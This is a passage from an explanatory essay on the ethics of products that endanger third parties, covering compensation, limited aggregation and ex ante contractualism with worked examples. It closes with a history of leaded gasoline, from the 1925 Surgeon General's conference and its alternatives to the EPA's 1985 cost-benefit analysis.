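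McCarthy also has to explain why making toast is permissible when low-risk Russian roulette isn't. He suggests that the shooter intends to impose a risk, whereas the person making toast only foresees one. In Smith's counterexample, a man with a broken toaster accepts a slice of toast as payment for playing low-risk roulette on a sleeper. He doesn't want to endanger anyone, yet his conduct is hardly better than that of a shooter who does. Smith proposes considering how normal a harm would be as well as how probable. A toaster fire would be abnormal because it calls for a special explanation, such as faulty wiring, while a shot from a gun that someone has loaded and fired does not. If that is right, a plant whose ordinary fumes kill a few neighbors every year seems more like roulette than like making toast, even if the risk to each neighbor is small.

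#### Payment

Nozick eventually relies heavily on compensation. He considers banning a risky act, allowing it if the person responsible pays everyone who is hurt, or allowing it if that person pays everyone who is exposed. Paying everyone exposed seems fairest to him but would be very cumbersome. Paying only the injured is simpler, although people who die cannot be compensated.

As a partial remedy, he suggests letting people sell the right to their own death payment while they are alive. If the payment were $5 million and the chance of dying 1 in 100,000, a buyer would pay at most $50 for it. Every exposed person would get something in advance, though $50 is far from full compensation for the one who is killed.

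On pollution, Nozick comes surprisingly close to a net benefit test. He says a society should presumably permit polluting activities whose benefits exceed their costs, including the damage to other people's houses, clothing and lungs. Noisy flights should be allowed if air passengers gain more from them than people near the airport lose. But he thinks the airlines or airports should pay for soundproofing and any remaining loss in home values, whereas the Kaldor–Hicks test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers.

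Compensation is hard to collect when a product harms many people slightly. Nozick gives the example of a polluter that imposes a cost of twenty cents on everyone in the United States. The total is tens of millions of dollars, but nobody would sue over twenty cents, so he suggests group lawsuits. Endörfer also sees compensation as an important part of a compromise, because outright bans would sacrifice very large benefits. A company that wants to use this defense has to show that its victims can collect compensation.

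### Relevant and irrelevant claims

A person can accept that gains to some sometimes offset harm to others and still deny that any number of television viewers' interests could outweigh the harm to Jones. Limited aggregation allows this position because it excludes claims that are too small relative to the competing claim.

Kamm describes a rescuer who can either save one person's life or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve has proposed a test for which claims are relevant, based on what people may do for themselves. Someone may perhaps save their own arm rather than a stranger's life, so enough lost arms could outweigh a death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches counts against a death.

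A hypothetical cleaning fluid shows how the sorting works. Fumes from its factory kill 10 neighbors a year. The fluid prevents infections that would kill 8 people and cause 10 others to lose a leg, and it saves ten million households a little scrubbing. Suppose that losing a leg is a tenth as bad as dying, that one household's scrubbing is a millionth as bad as dying, and that a claim is relevant only if it is at least a hundredth as serious as the claim against it.

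| Effect in one year | People | Seriousness (death = 1) | Adding everything | Adding relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors killed | 10 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Deaths prevented | 8 | 1 | +8 | +8 |
| Lost legs prevented | 10 | 0.1 | +1 | +1 |
| Scrubbing avoided | 10,000,000 | 0.000001 | +10 | 0 |
| Total | | | +9 | −1 |

The fluid passes if every claim counts, but not if only the relevant claims do. Adding a billion households would not change the total in the last column, but preventing two more deaths would make it positive.

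The main objection to limited aggregation uses a chain of small steps, like Norcross's descent from death to headaches. Suppose losing a hand is 0.05 as bad as dying and breaking a wrist is 0.001 as bad. Under limited aggregation, a rescuer should save 100 hands rather than one life, because a lost hand is serious enough to be relevant to a death and the total harm prevented is 5 rather than 1. The rescuer should also prevent 10,000 broken wrists rather than save the 100 hands, because a broken wrist is relevant to a lost hand and the total is 10 rather than 5. If "better to prevent" carries over from one step to the next, preventing the broken wrists is better than saving the life. But a broken wrist is too minor to be relevant to a death, so limited aggregation also implies that saving the life is better.

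A supporter can deny that "better to prevent" carries over from one comparison to the next. The three choices then form a circle, and a rescuer who could help any one of the groups seems to have no right answer. Voorhoeve's rule compares each claim with the strongest one competing with it. When a life is at stake, the broken wrists don't count, and the rescuer should save the hands. But if somebody else saves the life first, the wrists count again, and the rescuer should save the wrists instead of the hands, which is very odd.

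van Gils (2019) concludes that any version of this approach works only when there are no more than two groups of competing claimants. He recommends that followers of Scanlon adopt a different method that can handle any number of groups, even though it does not support Scanlon's verdict on Jones. The restriction is serious for products, which often cause and prevent injuries of many different grades. It matters less when a product offers only small conveniences on one side and causes deaths on the other.

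### What follows for products

Limited aggregation would reverse the benefit–cost result for the product that gave ten million customers $150 of value each and killed 100 people who never used it. If $150 is only a convenience to each customer, the benefits cannot justify the deaths, however many customers there are. The answer could change if some customers were so poor that they spent the money on food or medicine, because their claims would then be much more serious.

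The same reasoning counts against ordinary driving, since many trips are for convenience and cars kill people who are not in them. A supporter of limited aggregation can accept much lower speed limits, or she can judge drivers by the tiny risk each trip imposes on each person, as ex ante contractualists do. If she takes the second option, the maker of the $150 product can ask for the same treatment, provided the risk to each third party is just as small.

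The objection is weaker against products that save lives. Product A saves 1,000 people and kills 100, so people on both sides have their lives at stake. Their claims are therefore relevant to each other, and the larger group has ten times as many. Someone who still opposes A must agree with Taurek that the numbers don't count, or argue that causing a death is much worse than failing to prevent one. Nozick's constraints support the second argument, particularly if the 100 are neighbors who never agreed to the risk.

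Counting lives equally doesn't always help the manufacturer either. If product B is available, product A is still the worse choice, even though every claim is relevant. And if a company adds lives saved and minutes saved into one total, its case may depend on the minutes, so anyone who accepts limited aggregation should ask for the two figures separately.

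## The view that risk is permissible when each exposed person has reason to accept it

Some philosophers take a position between adding up everyone's gains and losses and refusing to let one person's gain offset another's loss. They ask whether each exposed person had good reason to accept the risk, given what anyone could know beforehand. On this view, a product that kills some people can be permissible if everyone it endangered had good prospects at the time, but a large total benefit cannot justify a product that endangers even a small group who get nothing in return.

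### Three vaccines

The most precise form of this position is ex ante contractualism. It keeps Scanlon's requirement that an act be justifiable to every individual, but measures each person's complaint by their prospects before the outcome is known. The philosopher Johann Frick defends this view with an example about vaccines in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Rüger works through the same example in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) to criticize the view.

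A virus will kill a million children unless the authorities produce one of three vaccines. Rüger scores death as 0 and a life in full health as 10, and supposes that life with one paralyzed leg is four-fifths as good.

| Vaccine | What it does | Expected deaths | Prospects of each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child but paralyzes one leg | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | Gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death | 1,000 | 9.99 |
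| 3 | Leaves 999,000 children in full health but cannot help 1,000 known children, who die | 1,000 | 10 for most, 0 for the 1,000 |

Frick would choose vaccine 2 over vaccine 1. Someone who cared about only one of the children, whichever child that was, would pick vaccine 2 because 9.99 is better than 8. Afterwards the authorities could honestly tell each bereaved family that they had done what was best for that child, as far as anyone could know at the time. They could not say this to any family if they had chosen vaccine 1.

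Vaccine 3 is different because the 1,000 children whom it cannot help would lose everything, and nobody could tell their parents that choosing it was in those children's interest. Under vaccine 1 no child falls more than 2 points short of full health, so Frick would choose vaccine 1 over vaccine 3. A utilitarian would disagree, because vaccine 3 produces a total of 9.99 million points and vaccine 1 produces only 8 million. Vaccine 2 also produces 9.99 million points, so Frick's method distinguishes between two products with the same net benefit.

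Scanlon originally judged principles ex post, by what actually happens to each person. On that approach, vaccine 1 also beats vaccine 2, because at least one child is practically certain to die if vaccine 2 is used, and death is a greater loss than losing a leg. The same would be true even if vaccine 2 were expected to fail only ten of the million children. Most parents would surely find that far too cautious. Scanlon has since changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

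### A fair system of risks

Every child in Frick's example needs a vaccine, so the risk and the benefit go to the same people, but the neighbors of a chemical plant may never use what it makes. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when something else can override it. He develops his answer by testing a series of rules.

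Hansson rejects the standard rule of adding up everyone's risks and benefits because it lets some people exploit others. He then considers requiring that each exposed person's benefits outweigh her own risks. But he gains nothing from a stranger's drive through Stockholm, so this rule could stop all car traffic, which brings back the paralysis problem.

Hansson's next rule lets people exchange a risk only for the same risk, "apples for apples, but not apples for pears." People who all drive, for example, can each accept the risk of being run over in exchange for the freedom to drive. But the rule would still forbid a useful kind of trade. Suppose one person uses only product B but lives beside the factory that makes product A, while another uses only A but lives beside the factory that makes B. Each bears a small risk for the other's benefit, and both may be better off than if the two factories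 closed. Hansson therefore asks whether the whole social system of risk-taking works to the exposed person's advantage.

A system of risk-taking can be to everyone's advantage and still be plainly unjust. Hansson imagines a society where one class leads a protected life and another does all the dangerous work, and where the workers are only slightly better off than they would be outside society altogether. His final proposal, which he calls preliminary, is that nobody should have to bear a risk unless it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A company would then have to justify exposing a particular Ms. Smith to the risk, whereas under the standard rule it only has to justify the risk itself.

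Hansson's proposal improves on the argument that gains and losses even out over many policies, because it requires that Ms. Smith herself come out ahead, while that argument only predicts that nearly everyone will. But it is hard to decide what counts as the system. If it includes clean water, hospitals and electricity, almost everyone is better off with it, and a company could use those benefits to justify any amount of fumes. If it includes only the company's own plant, hardly any neighbor who doesn't work there would be better off. It would be fairer to compare the system as it is with the same system without this particular exposure, because the hospitals don't justify the fumes if Ms. Smith could have the hospitals without them.

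The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a similar reply to the case of Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path. It argues that Jeb does benefit from living in a society where people may pursue their own goals in their own way, even when this imposes small risks on others. The reply has some force because the same freedom protects the Amish, but it would be much weaker if the airline could move the flight path cheaply.

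### Precautions, warnings and payment

Scanlon would interrupt a World Cup broadcast to free Jones from his electric shocks. Yet he would allow a company to build new transmission towers for better television reception, even though some of the builders will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. He requires that the builders agree to the risk and that the company take adequate precautions.

Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, uses the construction of a sports stadium to examine how much precaution is adequate. If the city spends $1 million on protecting passers-by, four pedestrians will probably die. If it spends $10 million, two will probably die, and if it spends $50 billion, one will. No sum reduces the number to zero. The first increase costs $4.5 million for each life saved, well below the $14.2 million that the U.S. Department of Transportation would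 accept. The second costs almost $50 billion for one life. Nearly everyone, including a benefit–cost analyst, would stop at $10 million, so Fried asks how a contractualist's "reasonable precautions" differ from those an analyst would recommend.

The answer may depend on who the pedestrians are. If the people who walk past the stadium also attend the games and pay for the precautions through their tickets, each has reason to want roughly what the analyst recommends. A pedestrian who hates sport and pays nothing would want the city to spend much more. Contractualists could give that pedestrian's wishes extra weight, but Fried finds no clear account of how much.

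Warnings are another common condition. Scanlon thinks people may have no valid complaint about a harm if officials gave them a good enough opportunity to avoid it. Fried points out that people can avoid most risks by giving something up, so the issue is whether it is reasonable to ask them to. Residents can stay indoors for a day while a crew removes toxic waste, but not for thirty years because a factory has opened nearby. Warnings therefore do more to justify risks to customers than risks to third parties.

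The third condition is compensation, which the US offers for vaccine injuries. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, and people with a covered injury can receive money without proving that the manufacturer did anything wrong. A tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against funds the program, so everyone who gets a vaccine contributes to payments for the few who are seriously hurt. The 1986 law set the payment for a death at $250,000, less than 2 percent of the department's value of a statistical life. That is far from full compensation, but the person who died had also received a vaccine whose expected benefit outweighed its risk.

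Ex ante contractualists struggle to explain why the program owes anybody money. If the authorities fully justified vaccine 2 to every family in advance, the families of the children who died have no remaining complaint. Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims are owed compensation for the harm they suffer.

One could reply that people would want compensation included from the start, as a kind of insurance. This works well for injuries that need years of care but less well for deaths, since someone with no dependents gains nothing from a payment after her own death and might prefer to save the 75 cents. An ex ante contractualist may have to accept that victims are owed only as much as people would have wanted to insure themselves for, or find a separate argument for paying them more.

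### Does the view forbid too much or change nothing?

Ashford (2003) argues in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* that contractualism would remain exceedingly demanding in any state of the world that people could realistically bring about, whereas utilitarianism would be much less demanding if the world were in better shape. The case of Jeb, which the encyclopedia traces partly to her article, shows how this problem arises for risk. If the person with the most to lose can reject a principle, Jeb can reject any principle that permits planes to fly over him.

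Fried argues that contractualists either forbid nearly everything or end up adding gains and losses under another name. She imagines a flu vaccine that kills one person in a million, given to ten million people. If the vaccine is judged ex post, each of the roughly ten people who die can reject it, since death is worse than flu for most people. Almost every useful activity eventually kills somebody, so this standard would forbid almost all of them, a result the philosopher John Broome called "moral gridlock." If the vaccine is judged ex ante, each of the ten million has a good reason to accept it, but a utilitarian would also recommend it.

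Vaccine 3 is the obvious counterexample, because ex ante contractualism and utilitarianism can disagree sharply when some people face much worse odds than others. Fried accepts this and thinks that giving such people a special say would often improve on ordinary aggregation. But she considers these cases uncommon for bodily harm and doubts that contractualists would stick to their principles if doing so required large sacrifices. Scanlon himself thought that banning air travel would be "too confining."

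Fried's own example suggests that unequal risks are not so rare. A city may want to put a toxic waste dump near a poor community, which she calls Poorville, because land there is already cheap and the dump will reduce its value by less. Poorville bears most of the risk and gets at best an ordinary share of the benefit. Fried says that disputes over land use often have this form, and Waisman's work on environmental risks suggests the same. Most people can share the risks of driving without much unfairness, but the most controversial products usually harm some groups much more than others. For those products, the view does differ from benefit–cost analysis.

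It is less clear what this view implies for Poorville. The city could impose the dump and pay the residents, but some might refuse any sum it was likely to offer. It could point to other projects that benefit them, though Fried notes that nobody has explained which projects to count or over how many years. It could also give Poorville a veto, but if every community in a similar position had one, many roads, power lines and treatment plants would never be built. Giving Poorville extra votes instead would avoid that problem, but the city's other residents could still outvote it, and there is no obvious way to decide how many extra votes it should have.

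Protecting the most exposed person can also lead to more deaths. In one of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman can stop the leak, but he would then have a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, and each of 10,000 people nearby will face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman is sent and ten if the gas is released. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair to him. Ex ante contractualism would require that refusal, as his complaint is 900 times as strong as any neighbor's. Many people would agree if two neighbors were expected to die, but fewer would if a thousand were.

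Frick accepts that there must be a limit. In another of his cases, a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner or spend the money on safety measures that would reduce 100 other miners' risk of death from 3 percent to 1 percent. The measures would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue the trapped miner, because no other miner has nearly as much at stake. With 1,000 other miners, the measures would save twenty lives on average, and he thinks that in this case the theory "goes too far" and must be supplemented with principles about overall well-being. Rüger objects that a defender of ex post contractualism could make the same exception whenever that theory had awkward implications.

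The concession shows that ex ante contractualism cannot settle every question about risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, draws a similar conclusion from public health, where saving the most people can conflict with helping those at greatest risk. He still thinks the theory identifies considerations that any ethics of risk should include. Bognar, however, in *Trading off lives and livelihoods*, argues against using contractualism to decide on lockdowns and similar measures, for which governments have traditionally relied on cost-benefit analysis.

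### Victims nobody can identify

Frick faces a harder problem when someone is certain to die but nobody knows who. Rüger changes vaccine 3 so that doctors have tested all the children and found that the vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer failure has destroyed the names. As far as anyone knows, each child has a 99.9 percent chance of full health, as with vaccine 2. Frick's method therefore permits the vaccine, but would forbid it if the doctors could recover the names.

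Rüger thinks knowing the children's names makes no moral difference. Suppose each of two such vaccines would fail a different unknown group of 1,000 children. The authorities choose one at random, and then the computer starts working again and reveals which children that vaccine will fail. Switching to the other vaccine would then be unfair, since it would only sacrifice the other 1,000 children instead. If learning the names is no reason to switch, Rüger argues, it can't be what makes a vaccine impermissible.

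He supports the point with a case in which a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them strong and one weak. The villain will shoot either at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong boxes, where flying debris will disfigure the hostages and reduce each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists say she should live, since no one else stands to lose nearly as much.

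Now suppose that the boxes are opaque, and nobody knows who is where. The prospects of each hostage are

- if he shoots at the weak box: (25/26 × 10) + (1/26 × 0) ≈ 9.62
- if he shoots at the strong boxes: (1/26 × 10) + (25/26 × 9.5) ≈ 9.52.

Every hostage should therefore prefer that he shoot at the weak box, and Frick's method requires letting the person inside die. With only 15 strong boxes, the answer would reverse. So the number of people facing a minor injury decides whether one person lives, which is what contractualists wanted to avoid. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating." His defense is that every hostage would have agreed to it, whereas Zeta would never agree once everyone knew where she was.

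Fried suspects that people's concern for identified victims is mostly emotional. She discusses two cases from Kamm. A town lets its ambulances speed because doing so saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm thinks the town may do this but may not forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian they can see, even if braking would result in five patients' deaths. Fried thinks the death of the pedestrian the driver can see is more vivid, but that both pedestrians' deaths are equally foreseeable. She thinks it odd for a principle to depend on what people happen to know at the moment they apply it.

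That dependence can also protect the wrong person. In a case from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz, 100 people work in a field that contains an unexploded mine. One bystander can disarm it but will certainly catch pneumonia if he does. If he doesn't, one worker will certainly suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker has only a 1 percent chance of being that person, so each worker's complaint is a tenth as strong as the bystander's, and on this view he may leave the mine where it is. Few people would accept this. A company could use the same reasoning to avoid any precaution that would certainly burden one known person and spread its benefits thinly over many others.

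Suikkanen proposes a compromise that considers both the harms that occur and the risks that people have to live under. It would let contractualists object on behalf of the person in the weak box without banning every activity that kills someone. How well it works depends on how much weight each consideration gets, and the two can easily support opposite conclusions.

For hazardous products, the dispute matters most when a company could find out who is vulnerable. Suppose a painkiller is fatal to people with a certain gene. Until someone tests for it, every patient has the same small risk and may have reason to accept the drug. A company could keep the risk equal by not testing. Frick's method need not permit this, since he allows the authorities to go ahead without identifying the victims only when there are justifiable limits on what they can spend to identify them. If the test costs a few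 dollars, the company should pay for it and keep the drug away from the people it would kill. Rüger would object to their deaths whether or not anyone had run the test.

### The test for a product

Someone who holds this view can ask of any product whether each exposed person expects to be better off with it than with the best alternative, after accounting for precautions and compensation.

On this view, product A is permissible if everyone faces the same odds and there is no other product. If product B is available, A is no longer permissible, because everyone has better prospects with B. If the 100 people A kills are neighbors who never use it, A is impermissible even without B, unless the company can pay them enough to make the risk worth taking.

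Payment can sometimes give people reason to accept a risk. The product that gave ten million customers $150 of value each also killed 100 people a year who never used it. Suppose its fumes reach ten million non-customers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from them in a given year. At the department's value of a statistical life, $142 a year would compensate each of them for the risk. The customers could pay that and still have $8 each, so everyone could expect to gain. The customers would actually have to pay, which the Kaldor–Hicks test does not require.

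If the fumes reached only 1,000 people, the total benefit and the number of deaths would be the same, but each of those people would have a 1 in 10 chance of dying every year. The customers could offer them almost $1.5 million each, and most would probably still refuse.

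## Leaded gasoline and the comparison with safer alternatives

Exhaust from leaded gasoline reached nearly everyone in the countries that used it, including infants and people who never owned a car. At a conference in Washington on May 20, 1925, the companies that sold the fuel argued that its benefit to society outweighed its harm. The benefit they described was real, but other fuels could have provided much of it.

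### Why engineers wanted an antiknock

Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors and president of the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, opened the conference by explaining the engineering (U.S. Public Health Service proceedings, 1925). In a car engine, a piston draws gasoline and air into a cylinder and squeezes them, a spark ignites the mixture, and the hot gas drives the piston back down. Squeezing the mixture into a smaller space, called raising the compression, gets more work out of each gallon. Kettering said that cars used only about 5 percent of the energy in their gasoline, and that engineers could already build engines at least 50 percent more efficient.

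The obstacle was the fuel, because ordinary gasoline could burn 60 or 70 times faster than normal under high compression. This caused an audible knock, wasted energy as heat absorbed by the cylinder walls, and could damage the engine. Kettering's team found that adding 3 percent iodine or 2 percent aniline stopped the knock, but nobody could supply enough of either. Benzol, an older name for benzene, also worked, but it had to make up 40 percent of the fuel. Tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, worked at only about one part in 1,300.

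At first the burned lead caked onto the spark plugs. The team solved this by adding a bromine compound, so that the lead left the engine with the exhaust and went into the street.

The additive saved no gasoline by itself. Kettering's assistant Thomas Midgley explained in a form letter, quoted in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994), that it only stopped the knock in an ordinary low-compression car. The savings would come later, if manufacturers redesigned their engines and people bought the new cars.

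### The conference

In October 1924, the lead additive killed five workers who made it at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, after causing hallucinations and violent delirium. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey owned together, suspended sales on May 5, 1925. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming then brought together more than 100 people from industry, government, universities and labor groups, though no federal law allowed him to ban the fuel.

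A Dr. Thompson of the Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, urged the conference to look at the problem as a whole. He said that nobody liked to match "the life of a man against the life of a Nation," but that there were things to consider on both sides. He thought people saw immediate dangers more easily than industrial advantages that might matter more.

Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, argued that leaded gasoline would conserve oil. He said that industrial civilization depended on oil and that the President had appointed a committee to find ways of conserving it. After years of research, the companies had "this apparent gift of God," tetraethyl lead. Three cubic centimeters would make a gallon of gasoline go perhaps 50 percent further, or 100 percent if the more optimistic engineers were right. Kettering expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons that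 year. Howard's figures implied that the same driving would eventually take 8 billion gallons, or 6 billion on the more optimistic estimate.

Howard asked whether the companies should abandon leaded gasoline because animals had died in some experiments. He wanted "not fears but facts" to settle the matter, and he thought most of the facts presented that day favored lead.

Grace Burnham, director of the Workers' Health Bureau, replied that lead was "not a gift of God" for the 11 men it had killed or the 149 it had poisoned. She had added up the poisonings that company speakers had reported that day. Her death count was probably too low, since a 1936 du Pont company history put the number at 17, according to Kovarik. Burnham had also questioned the evidence that ordinary users were safe. Perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 people handled leaded gasoline at work, and she had heard of only 30 medical examinations.

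Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, objected that Howard spoke as if the question were new. Henderson had letters, beginning in March 1922, in which the company asked him to investigate the additive's safety. He had offered to do so if he could work freely, and he believed other experts had too, but the company dropped the matter. E. W. Webb answered for the company that it had commissioned studies from the Bureau of Mines and Columbia University and had stopped sales voluntarily. Both men could be right, since the company did pay for research, but its contract with the Bureau gave General Motors the right to approve the manuscripts.

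Howard demanded facts, but lead builds up in the body over years, so the best evidence about public exposure could come only from people who had already breathed the exhaust for a long time. Henderson had made this point a month earlier in a speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. He predicted that conditions would worsen "so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed.

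The conference discussed a way to collect evidence without exposing the whole country. A Pennsylvania health official complained that halting sales would leave investigators with nobody to examine. Henderson and Haven Emerson of Columbia University replied that a limited number of garages could receive the fuel for study while public sales remained suspended. Howard said the company was inclined to agree that stopping was wise, but he objected "most strenuously" to the conference demanding it. In the end, the delegates asked Cumming to appoint seven experts and praised the company's decision to suspend sales.

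### The committee's answer

In January 1926, the seven experts reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" ethyl gasoline, provided that the states regulated its distribution and use (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*). They relied partly on a study of drivers and garage workers, in which some of the exposed workers had damaged red blood cells but none showed obvious lead poisoning.

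The committee acknowledged that this evidence was weak because it had studied few people for a short time. It warned that the fuel might prove more dangerous if its use became widespread, and that even the slight storage of lead it had observed might eventually cause chronic disease. Howell and colleagues therefore insisted that the investigation continue, but it did not. For the next four decades, most research on lead came from a laboratory run by Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl Corporation's medical director.

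The committee also had poor information about how much lead people would breathe. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, describes how one member, Reid Hunt of Harvard, made a tentative estimate from a test in the company's laboratory. The company's chemists could not find 70 percent of the lead when they tested the exhaust, and concluded that it had stayed in the engine. Half of the remainder was in the crankcase oil, so only 15 percent seemed to reach the air. But an engine cannot store lead indefinitely. When independent researchers measured the air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than Hunt had expected.

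Neither the conference nor the committee compared lead with anything else. According to the *New York World*, the organizers had planned to hear from people who claimed to have safer additives, but decided at the last minute that the subject was outside the conference's task. In *A century of tragedy*, Kovarik (2021) blames pressure from the car and oil industries for the loss of a second day of hearings. Another reason was that Henderson had asked the conference to finish that evening, because he and his colleagues were paying their own expenses and neglecting their work.

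C.-E. A. Winslow, a Yale professor on the committee, recommended an intensive search for antiknocks with less poisonous metals or no metal at all. The committee left this recommendation out of its final report.

### Other ways to stop the knock

Kettering had told the conference that aromatics (a group of compounds that includes benzene) and alcohols allowed high compression without knock. His reservation was about supply, since he couldn't get the same result "in the great volume of fuel of the paraffin series," the compounds that made up most American gasoline. Midgley had gone much further in April 1925, when he told the American Chemical Society that, as far as science knew, tetraethyl lead was the only material available.

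Midgley's own work contradicted him. In October 1921 he drove a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on gasoline containing 30 percent alcohol and told other engineers that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages." He also privately advised Navy fliers planning to cross the Pacific to use a blend of gasoline, benzol and alcohol, because leaded fuel still caused trouble with valves and spark plugs. According to a du Pont history, General Motors had wanted high-compression engines partly because they would be easier to switch to alcohol when oil ran short.

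Historians who defend the alternatives have good evidence that the companies knew about them. It is harder to show that any of them could have replaced lead everywhere, and the industry had serious arguments about quantity:

- In about 1921 Kettering said that replacing all gasoline with alcohol would take more than half of the country's farmland.
- Alcohol from straw and corn stalks would spare the food crops, but Midgley put its cost at $2 a gallon.
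- Midgley's colleague T. A. Boyd calculated that all the coal mined in 1920 could yield only about 900 million gallons of benzene.
- Prohibition made alcohol hard to obtain even for experiments, and a large fuel industry would have had to keep it from drinkers.

The farmland figure is misleading because an antiknock blend replaces only part of the gasoline. Kovarik reports that 10 to 20 percent alcohol stopped knock as well as lead did. If a full replacement needed half the farmland, a 20 percent blend would need about a tenth, which is still a great deal of land. Blending all 12 billion gallons of fuel at 20 percent would have taken 2.4 billion gallons of alcohol a year, about 24 times what American distillers made for industry in 1921. There would not have been enough benzol either. At 40 percent of the mix, Boyd's 900 million gallons would have treated 2.25 billion gallons of fuel, less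 than a fifth of the total.

But the companies did not have to treat the whole gasoline supply in 1925. They had sold about 300 million gallons of leaded gasoline in 27 months. The same volume of a 20 percent alcohol blend would have used 60 million gallons of alcohol, well under a year's industrial output, though other industries were already buying that alcohol. Most American gasoline did not contain lead until years later, so producers of a substitute would have had time to expand.

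Cost was probably less of an obstacle than supply. Drivers paid a premium of about three cents a gallon for Ethyl, although the lead in it cost only about one cent. In a 20 percent blend, a three-cent premium would have paid for alcohol that cost up to 15 cents a gallon more than gasoline. Alcohol at $2 a gallon was far too expensive, but the Ford Motor Company told Winslow that a German firm was making synthetic alcohol for 10 to 20 cents. This is weaker evidence of a cheap, safe alternative than it seems, because the price did not include shipping and the alcohol was probably methanol, which is itself poisonous.

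Better refining was the most important alternative in the long run. According to Kovarik, new refining methods raised gasoline's octane rating, which measures resistance to knock, by 20 to 30 points. The usual dose of lead added about 9. In a 1960 interview, Howard agreed with Boyd that refining had improved fuel more than lead had. But lead could still add its 9 points to a better gasoline, and some refiners had improved their fuel to compete with Ethyl.

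In a memo to Kettering soon after the conference, Howard listed three kinds of substitutes that were already on sale. He thought two were generally too weak to justify a premium price, but he rated benzol blends equal or superior to Standard's leaded gasoline. Standard sold a benzol blend around Baltimore and Washington, where it was so well established that the company could not replace it with Ethyl.

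A German additive called iron carbonyl was a less certain alternative to lead. Kettering was excited by it in late 1924 because it seemed cheap and not poisonous, but when he tried it in a Buick, it fouled the spark plugs. The German manufacturer denied that it wore out engines and sold it in Europe from 1926. Ethyl's chemists later said they had never solved the engine wear problem.

Some substitutes also had health risks. Benzene is linked to leukemia, and *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review, warns against replacing lead with either benzene or manganese. The review still calls the addition of lead a catastrophe for global health. Alcohol and better refining look like the strongest parts of the historians' case. Benzol seems useful but limited, and less healthy than either.

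### What the lead did

The US Environmental Protection Agency began to phase lead out of gasoline in 1973. In March 1985, it announced that it would cut the limit from 1.10 to 0.10 grams of lead per leaded gallon from the start of 1986 (EPA 1985). *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues 1985), the analysis behind the decision, made the comparison that the 1925 conference had left out. The analysts ran a computer model of American refineries under each limit, with the same demand for fuel. The difference in cost between the two runs was the cost of replacing the lead with more refining or other additives.

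| Effect of the stricter limit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's health and schooling | +600 |
| Adult blood pressure | +5,897 |
| Other pollutants | +222 |
| Car maintenance | +914 |
| Fuel economy | +187 |
| Extra refining | −608 |
| Net benefit (rounded separately) | +7,213 |

The alternatives cost more to produce than lead, as the companies had always said, but lead corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs. Maintenance and fuel savings alone came to $1.1 billion, so by 1986 removing most of the remaining lead would have paid for itself even without any health benefit to children. That result depends on modern refineries, so it can't be applied directly to 1925.

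Most of the net benefit came from the blood pressure estimate, which was also the least settled. The analysts estimated that the stricter limit would prevent about 5,000 deaths in 1986 among white men aged 40 to 59, and valued each at $1 million. The agency did not rely on this research in setting the limit because it was so new. Without the blood pressure estimate, the net benefit was still $1.3 billion. EPA (2018) described a review of 15 of the agency's own analyses and credited the study of lead in fuel with the largest increase in net benefits, $6.7 billion.

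The estimated benefit to children now looks much too low. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that the new limit would keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood in 1986. They valued this at about $3,500 a child, saved on medical care and, in some cases, three years of extra teaching. They did not count permanent damage or any benefit to children who were already below 25.

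Doctors no longer regard such levels as safe. The US now uses 3.5 micrograms as the level for identifying children with unusually high exposure, and researchers have found no level that is harmless. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a 2025 review, reports that a national survey in 1976–80 found nearly 80 percent of young children above 10 micrograms and 99.8 percent above 5. Children took in lead from paint and food cans as well as gasoline. The agency's analysts attributed about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s to gasoline.

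The best-known estimate of the total damage is by McFarland and colleagues (2022), who calculated that childhood exposure to leaded gasoline had lowered the combined IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, a paper from October 2026, summarizes their results. More than 170 million of those Americans had childhood lead levels above the threshold that concerned doctors at the time. The loss averages about 2.6 points per person across a population of about 320 million, though some people lost far more than others.

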